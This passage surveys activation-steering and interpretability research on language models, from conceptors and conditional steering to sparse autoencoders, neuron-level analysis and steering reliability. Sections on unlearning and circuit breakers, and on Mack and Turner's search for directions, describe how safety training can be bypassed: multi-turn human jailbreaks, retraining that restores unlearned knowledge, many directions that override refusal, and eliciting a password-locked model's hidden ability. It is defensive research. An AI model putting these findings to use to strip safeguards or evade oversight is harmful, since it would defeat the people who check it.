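A conceptor describes a concept by a matrix instead of a direction. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, compute it from activations on examples of the concept:

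C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, with R = the average of aaᵀ

a′ = βCa

α sets how selective the matrix is, and β rescales the result. C shrinks an activation by a different factor along each of the matrix's axes. With α = 1, an activation keeps 90% of its component along an axis where the examples have a mean square of 9, but only 9% along an axis where they have a mean square of 0.1. This moves the activation towards the region that the examples occupy, which can have many dimensions.

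Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, went back to addition and used covariance to remove accidental features, such as topic, from the vector. Their method needs examples of several concepts. It takes the difference between the target's average and the average of all the class averages, then projects it onto a subspace:

v = P(μ_target − μ_all)

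The projection P keeps the directions in which the target concept's activations are widely scattered around the overall average and the other concepts' activations are not. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the target's scatter matrix minus the other concepts' average scatter matrix. In a test with ten concepts, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the examples from one topic. The vector's steering score fell by 46% without the projection and by 12% with it.

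They also compared several kinds of steering. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B on a scale of 0 to 100. The truthfulness column gives the same combined TruthfulQA score as the results for Inference-Time Intervention. For personality and emotion, a language model judged how strongly the text expressed the trait, and the results include only settings that kept the text fluent and relevant.

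| Method | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Affine map for each coordinate | 81.6 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Rotation | 82.1 | 62.8 | 27.2 |
| Projected vector, default settings | 89.3 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Projected vector, tuned | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Neither the affine map nor rotation beat simple addition on any of the three tests, so a more elaborate operation does not guarantee better steering. However, the developers of a competing method ran these tests and chose every method's settings using the evaluation prompts. With default settings, their own vector did slightly worse than contrastive activation addition on personality but kept its lead on emotion and truthfulness.

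### Adjusting the strength to the input

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that contrastive activation addition ignores how much of a behaviour is already present. Zou and colleagues had already tried a rule that used the sign of the activation's score. Conditional steering goes further and leaves some inputs unchanged:

a′ = a + g(a)αv

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee et al., 2024) introduced a method that sets the gate g to 1 if the activation is similar enough to a second vector, which represents a condition, and to 0 otherwise. The condition could be the topic of a request, for example, so that a model declines legal questions but answers others normally. The result depends on both vectors and the similarity threshold, and an error in the gate means steering the wrong inputs.

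Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replaced the gate with a strength that varies continuously:

a′ = a + (c · a + c₀)d

The direction d comes from a probe and stays fixed. Training adjusts only c and c₀, separately for each layer, to make the wanted completions more probable. If c is zero, this is ordinary steering with a fixed strength of c₀ at each layer. The formula also matches that of a simplified, one-direction version of ReFT, except that ReFT learns the direction too.

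Hsu and colleagues tested 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step reasoning and writing C++ code, on four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 50 to 200 labelled prompts for finding the direction and 10 example completions for learning the strength. The variable strength beat the best fixed strength in nearly every combination of model and task, and it took less time to find because it didn't require generating and grading text at many settings. It could also make one field of a structured output more positive and another more negative, which a constant strength can't do.

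An adaptive rule does not always beat a fixed strength. One method that used a probe as a soft gate did about as well or worse, perhaps because it applied one overall multiplier to all layers. Hsu and colleagues report that their method matched or exceeded ReFT and LoRA, but they gave those methods only 10 examples and one direction per layer, so the result shows an advantage over fine-tuning only when data are scarce.

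Another benefit of keeping the probe's direction is that the direction used for steering also detects the concept. When Hsu and colleagues used the directions learned by ReFT and LoRA as probes, they detected the concepts only slightly better than random directions did. On several tasks, even a random direction could steer the model once its strength depended on the input. A vector that produces a behaviour is therefore not necessarily the model's own representation of it.

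### Training that reshapes representations

Anyone who runs a steered model on their own hardware can leave out the steering vector, so developers who publish a model's weights need protections that are part of the weights. Ordinary safety training is one, but Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction. Two other methods from 2024 target the model's internal representation of harmful content instead of its decision to refuse.

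Representation misdirection for unlearning tries to make a model lose dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The method needs one set of texts on the dangerous subject and another of ordinary texts. It picks a random direction u and trains a few layers with two terms:

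forget = the average of ‖a′(dangerous text) − cu‖²

retain = the average of ‖a′(ordinary text) − a(ordinary text)‖²

loss = forget + α · retain

The activation a comes from the original model and a′ from the model being trained. The first term replaces the activations for dangerous text with the same meaningless vector of length c, so that later layers receive no useful information. The second keeps all other activations unchanged.

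In Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but scores fell more in related subjects such as virology and computer security. A more serious weakness is that the knowledge seems to be hidden rather than deleted. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that a small amount of further training, even on unrelated text, could restore most of it.

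Circuit breakers aim to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is writing it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), whose lead author was also Andy Zou, trains adapters in the manner of LoRRA, but without a target direction:

reroute = max(0, cos(a(harmful text), a′(harmful text)))

retain = ‖a(harmless text) − a′(harmless text)‖

The first term is zero when the new activation is at a right angle to the old one or points further away from it. Any activation that meets this condition is acceptable, so the method doesn't need a random target or a chosen length for one. Training gradually shifts weight from the first term to the second. Because the loss depends on the harmful answer rather than the wording of the request, the protection should also apply to attacks not in the training data.

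The average success rate of harmful requests across a range of automated attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed. But people can be more effective than automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), human testers who spread their requests over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against several defences, including circuit breakers. The training examples define what counts as harmful, and a long conversation can approach the same content through text that doesn't resemble those examples.

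### Data, operations and costs

| Method | Data needed | Operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Hundreds of A/B pairs | Add a fixed vector | About five minutes on one GPU to make; almost nothing per token |
| Function vector | Prompts with worked examples, plus shuffled copies | Add the summed outputs of selected heads | Repeated runs for every head; almost nothing per token |
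| Bi-directional preference optimisation | Questions with a wanted and an opposite answer | Add a trained vector | Training of one vector; almost nothing per token |
| ReFT | Inputs with correct outputs | Replace coordinates in a small subspace | 18 minutes on one GPU for 1,000 examples; a fixed cost per prompt |
| Affine map | More examples per class than the model's width, or simplified covariances | Multiply by a matrix and add a vector | Matrix roots once; one matrix product per token |
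| Rotation | Contrasting examples | Turn the activation within a plane | Little to set up; a few dot products per token |
| Conceptor | Examples of the concept | Multiply by a matrix | One matrix inverse; one matrix product per token |
| Projected vector | Examples of several concepts | Add a fixed vector | One eigenvector calculation; almost nothing per token |
| Conditional steering | Examples of the behaviour and of the condition | Add a vector if a gate opens | Search for a threshold; a comparison with the condition vector at run time |
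| Contextual steering | 50 to 200 labelled prompts and 10 completions | Add a vector with a computed strength | Short training; one dot product per layer and token |
| Representation misdirection | Dangerous and ordinary texts | Change the weights of a few layers | Training; nothing at run time |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful and harmless texts | Change the weights through adapters | Training; nothing at run time once the adapters are merged |

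## Features learned without labels (2023 to 2026)

Nearly all the methods described so far start from a concept that a researcher can already name and illustrate with texts. An auditor looking for a fault that nobody has thought of cannot collect such texts. The underlying problem, according to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, is that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each part of a network performs but not why it leads to the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

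In a transformer, a neuron is one of the numbers computed between the two matrices of a feed-forward block. Many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to things that appear to have nothing in common. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

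cats = (1, 0), cars = (−0.5, 0.87), bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about cats produces the activation (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later layer that ignores negative scores detects only cats. A text about both cats and cars produces the sum, (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts are still detectable at half strength. When all three concepts are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also explains the odd neurons, because the first number in the activation changes for all three concepts.

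Random directions overlap less in larger spaces. In 2,880 dimensions, two random directions of length one typically have a dot product of about 0.02, so a model can fit far more than 2,880 directions that barely interfere with one another. But a neuron that responds to several concepts does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a model could give every concept its own perpendicular direction and still have such neurons, if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

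### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions from activations alone. It is a small network with two layers, which researchers train on a large number of activations from a frozen model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following version. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers called features:

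fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ for each feature:

x̂ = b₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all the directions and constants to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, and so favours explanations that use only a few. It includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ.

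The earlier example shows why the penalty helps find the right directions. A dictionary with entries for left, right, up and down could also rebuild the activation for cars, but it would need 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37. An entry along the cars direction needs a total of 1. However, the penalty also makes feature values too small. If one feature alone should have a value of 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder gives it a value of 0.9.

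The features come without names. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common, or ask a language model to do so. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, GPT-3.5 labelled one of 16,384 features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model "words related to safety and security". A label like this summarises the inputs that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output.

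To steer with a feature, researchers usually clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen value c whatever the input. If dᵢ has length one, this amounts to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Unlike ordinary steering, clamping changes the activation less when the feature is already close to the chosen value, c. Setting c to zero switches the feature off. A demonstration on Neuronpedia strengthens a feature for California, and the model then gives Sacramento as the capital of Texas.

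### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a one-layer transformer, decomposing its 512 neurons into about 4,000 features. Some of these responded only to Arabic script or only to DNA sequences. A human rater scored how interpretable neurons and features were, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

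It was unclear whether a method tested on a one-layer model would work on a commercial chatbot. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text.

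The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The texts that activate it most strongly nearly all refer to the bridge, while weaker activations include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 examples for each of four features. It rated all the strongly activating texts as highly consistent with the proposed labels. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show how well labels fit a typical feature.

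They then clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value. When asked about its physical form, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version in May 2024, and it brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. The experiment shows that the direction has the effect its label suggests. But it gives little evidence about the feature's role in ordinary use, because the clamped value was so far above the recorded maximum.

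The dictionaries were also incomplete. Their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. In the smallest, which had 1 million features, only 2% never became active. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

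How much the missing part matters depends on the measure. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction makes its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda replied that it is difficult to convert worse predictions into an equivalent reduction in training computation, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

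### Tests on practical tasks

*Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of clamping 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias. Clamping within a moderate range could change the model's answers without much harm to its general abilities, but outside that range those abilities declined. The effects did not always match the features' labels. For example, a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias also changed the model's bias about age. But one feature associated with neutrality reduced bias along all nine social dimensions tested.

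Later work at Anthropic examined groups of three to five features that had similar standard descriptions, though only one feature in each group steered the answer to a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed related to blue, but one of them responded to texts that weren't specifically about blue, and its effect wasn't specific to blue either. Choosing a feature by its label is therefore unreliable unless someone also tests its effect.

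Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more damaging comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the activations did better than probes on autoencoder features, plausibly because a probe on features can use only the information that the autoencoder has kept. The team cut back its work on autoencoders several months before *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's broader change of direction. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, also ranked autoencoders below simpler methods.

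Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests evaluate them on the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders are meant for people who don't yet know what to label. Someone who can already label examples of harmful intent, for instance, should train a probe on those examples instead.

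According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's researchers start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly, look for important active features, such as distress or awareness of being tested, and then monitor other transcripts for them. Finding the important features is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or particular words.

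A group of Anthropic Fellows therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training an autoencoder. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. However, the averaged features identified the right turn among ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses the specific words. Neither test measures whether the features would help an auditor find a fault that other methods miss, and the case for autoencoders depends on that.

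Anthropic has also developed other tools that need no labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features with a written description, from which a second model has to rebuild the activation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models and towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

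### Searching for directions by their effects

An autoencoder learns only from activations that occur in its training texts. Mack and Turner (2024) point out in *Deep Causal Transcoding* that training therefore gives it a reason to leave out features that are never active in those texts. This is a serious gap for an auditor, since a behaviour with a secret trigger would stay inactive in ordinary text. Mack and Turner instead disturb the model and look for directions with large effects. In an earlier version, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, they trained a vector at an early layer to change later activations as much as possible, using as little as one prompt.

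Deep causal transcoding also models what kind of change each vector causes. Let θ be a direction of length one, which the researcher multiplies by a fixed strength and adds at an early layer. Δ(θ) is the resulting change in the activations about ten or more layers later, averaged over tokens and prompts. The method approximates this function with a small network:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αₖσ(vₖ · θ)uₖ

Each term pairs an input direction vₖ with an output direction uₖ. If θ points along vₖ, the later activations should move along uₖ by an amount that depends on αₖ. Researchers can therefore steer with vₖ, or suppress the behaviour by removing uₖ from the later layer's activations. The gap between the layers acts as a filter because a random vector's effect tends to fade with depth, while important effects persist.

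Mack and Turner match the derivatives of the two functions at θ = 0, which describe how the later activations begin to respond. Fitting the network to random vectors would be wasteful, because in thousands of dimensions almost every random θ is nearly perpendicular to every vₖ. If σ is linear, only the first derivatives matter, and a standard matrix decomposition finds the directions. These directions are always perpendicular, so there cannot be more of them than the model has dimensions. The exponential version, σ(z) = eᶻ − 1, also uses higher derivatives and allows the directions to overlap, as superposition requires. It is not guaranteed to find the true directions, but it worked best in their tests.

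On a 7-billion-parameter model, the search found 512 steering vectors from a single prompt in about 30 seconds. One test used a mathematics model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it solved 3% of the problems in a standard set. The best vector raised this to 23%, or 32% of the performance locked behind the password. The method can therefore reveal part of a hidden ability. Most of the other tests concerned vectors that override safety training. Mack and Turner found more than 200 linearly independent directions with that effect, so a developer who blocks one direction may leave many others open.

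### Back to single neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the evidence for superposition itself. He had helped find some of the original examples in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, and now attributes them to that network's design. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He also treats each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. This estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one counts weak activations and related meanings.

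*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives more exact results for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like the gpt-oss models, this model sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

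Whether other models are equally sparse is less clear. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
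|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share of neurons needed rises from 7.8% to 12% when the count includes an always-active expert that they had left untouched. These counts concern how many neurons an explanation has to cover, not whether each neuron has a clear meaning.

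Even if every neuron were perfectly interpretable, the residual stream would still have superposition. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors have to overlap. But interpretable neurons would provide a set of directions without the need to train an autoencoder.

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program in November 2026 build on this idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle.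 An automatic description of its inputs didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. For each concept, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the output of the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce. This required no labelled examples or further training. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

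The same division holds for autoencoders, where labels help most with detecting a known concept. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. When Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, they found signs that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Łucki and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by retraining such models.

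## How reliable steering is and what it costs the model (2024 to 2026)

Nearly all the steering results described so far are averages over many inputs. An average can rise even when steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and anyone who steers a model used by real people needs to know how often this happens. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect of steering on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

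### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of which a language model had written to test personality traits and other behaviours. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's score for the option that matches the behaviour, before softmax, and subtracted its score for the other option. They recorded this difference, m, at seven steering strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Steerability is the slope of the line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

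steerability = Σ λm(λ) / Σ λ²

Suppose one question has differences of −1, 1 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, and another has differences of 1, 0.5 and 0. The slopes are 2 and −0.5. Their average is 0.75, so steering appears to work, but the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on the second question. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable.

In every dataset, the slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning they had negative slopes. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues for a general rate of 30–50%, but they report rates near one half only for some datasets. In one corrigibility dataset, most slopes were close to a high positive value.

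The answer format explains some of the variation. The researchers balanced the training pairs so that A and B, and "Yes" and "No", matched the behaviour equally often, but the vectors tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes". Some datasets were also easier to steer towards A and others towards B. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually also easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is inconvenient, since people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

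### From multiple choice to free text

These results come from multiple-choice questions, which can make steering look more effective than it is. The prompt already contains both options, so the vector only has to change which of two answer letters the model picks, and it was computed from those same tokens. In free text, the model has to produce the behaviour itself and sustain it for many tokens.

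In one example from *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat with the corrigibility vector and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose to authorise the change when the prompt included the two answer options, but when the prompt omitted them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

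Judging steering by one generated text can also miss an effect. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-term rewards and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. It chose to wait. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another sample could have chosen the car now. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

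They therefore measured how steering changes the likelihood of prepared answers. For 50 open-ended questions per behaviour, GPT-4 wrote one answer that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. On the quarter of answers for which the unsteered model's preference was weakest, Inference-Time Intervention raised the rescaled log-likelihood of truthful answers by 0.08 and lowered that of untruthful ones by 0.08. The corrigibility vector lowered it for both kinds of answer, by 0.01 for matching answers and 0.04 for opposing ones, and the vector for short-term rewards lowered it by 0.02 and 0.05. A weakness of the test is that Llama might never write the sentences that GPT-4 supplied.

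Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, let four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write freely. The vectors and strengths had all been chosen on multiple-choice questions. A language model then rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
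| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose slightly whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, which looks more like a general disturbance than control. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the ratings against human judgements.

### Whether results carry over to other models

According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, researchers mostly evaluate steering methods on datasets made for each method and often leave out common benchmarks and the datasets of earlier work. Many papers also test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The methods included function vectors and task vectors. A task vector replaces an activation with one recorded from a prompt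 that contains worked examples.

The third method, DoLa, changes the output probabilities instead of the activations. It uses the model's final matrix to turn an earlier layer's activation into token probabilities, then favours tokens that became more likely between that layer and the last:

score(token) = log(p_last(token) / p_early(token))

DoLa applies this score only to tokens that already have a fairly high probability at the last layer. It is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually in the later layers.

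Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA questions with one right answer, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. Accuracy did not change for five other models and fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for the remaining three, even with the best settings for each model. The researchers also corrected a scoring error in the original DoLa study, which had reported that Llama 7B improved from 41% to 64% on a measure that allows several right answers. The corrected figure was 52%, not 64%. DoLa probably failed on some models because right and wrong answers become more probable at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one does little to tell them apart.

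The effects of function vectors and task vectors, tested on 11 tasks such as antonyms and translation, also varied greatly between models. Across the three methods, several model families showed no improvement or got worse even after extensive tuning.

This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues, who found that much the same datasets were steerable in both models they tested (a rank correlation of 0.77) and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But they compared only two models, and Da Silva and colleagues did not test contrastive activation addition. Even for that method, Raj found that the best layers were about a third to half of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5. A method's success on one model is therefore a reason to try it on another, but not to assume it will work there.

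### Why some vectors fail

A steering vector is an average of differences, and it can represent those differences poorly. In the worked example at the beginning, the differences within the two pairs were (2,0) and (4,−2), and their average was v = (3,−1). The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosines between v and the two differences are 0.95 and 0.99, so v represents both well. The differences (6,6) and (0,−8) also average to v, but their cosines with it are only 0.45 and 0.32, so v represents them much less well.

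Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, tested whether this agreement predicts steering. It used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the kind of datasets that Tan and colleagues had studied. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. One can measure separation as the distance between the two average scores, divided by the spread of scores within each class:

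separation = (average positive score − average negative score) / standard deviation

If the two groups overlap, adding v moves many activations to places that don't clearly belong to either.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if a dataset contained badly written pairs or mixed several behaviours under one label. The measurements are useful either way because a researcher can make them before steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to other measures, including the shape of the activations' distribution.

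*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed steering attempts into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation had a negative score on the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, but the added vector may have been too weak to offset the negative score. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where the model was highly sensitive to small changes in its activations.

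*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* also links sensitivity with failure. It looks for the directions in which a small change to the steering vector changes behaviour most. Steering with only the part of a vector that lay along these directions reversed the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. An ordinary steering vector may therefore contain components that counteract the rest of it.

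### Invented facts and repetition

Stronger steering can strengthen a weak effect, but it also damages the text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models that were summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 contrastive pairs, and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

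Steering could control topic, sentiment and readability. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average sentiment score of news summaries rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. Toxicity hardly changed below a strength of 2, probably because of the models' safety training.

Above a strength of 2, the quality of the summaries fell substantially in every model, though less in larger models. The models first invented facts that suited the steering vector, then at higher strengths began to repeat words associated with it. Sentiment vectors led to more invention than readability vectors, perhaps because a model can simplify a sentence without changing the facts but has to change them to summarize a gloomy article cheerfully. Steering toward toxicity had the worst trade-off between effect and quality. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, quality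 dropped sharply at strengths above 1, before the summaries became toxic at all.

An average score can also hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

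### Thirty-six traits, alone and in combination

Getting a model to write in a personal style may require several steering vectors at once. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tuned the layer and strength for each vector, looking for settings that kept the text's coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher.

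Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the easiest traits to produce in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and the third person were among the hardest. Most of the easier traits are already common in chatbot writing and affect a whole text, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

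Many vectors were less effective on summaries and emails than on short questions like those used to compute them. Vectors for headings and for addressing the reader as "you" transferred poorly in both models, but the vector for tweet style did much better on the new task. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because different language models judged the two settings on different scales.

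For pairs of traits, Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining vectors. One removes the overlap between the vectors before adding them, one applies them at different layers, and one averages them at their individually tuned strengths. Another scales each vector to length one, averages them, and multiplies the result by a common strength α:

a′ = a + α · (1/n) Σ vⱼ/‖vⱼ‖

The table shows average scores from 0 to 100, with the change in trait expression from using each vector alone in brackets:

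| Method | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Tuned average | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
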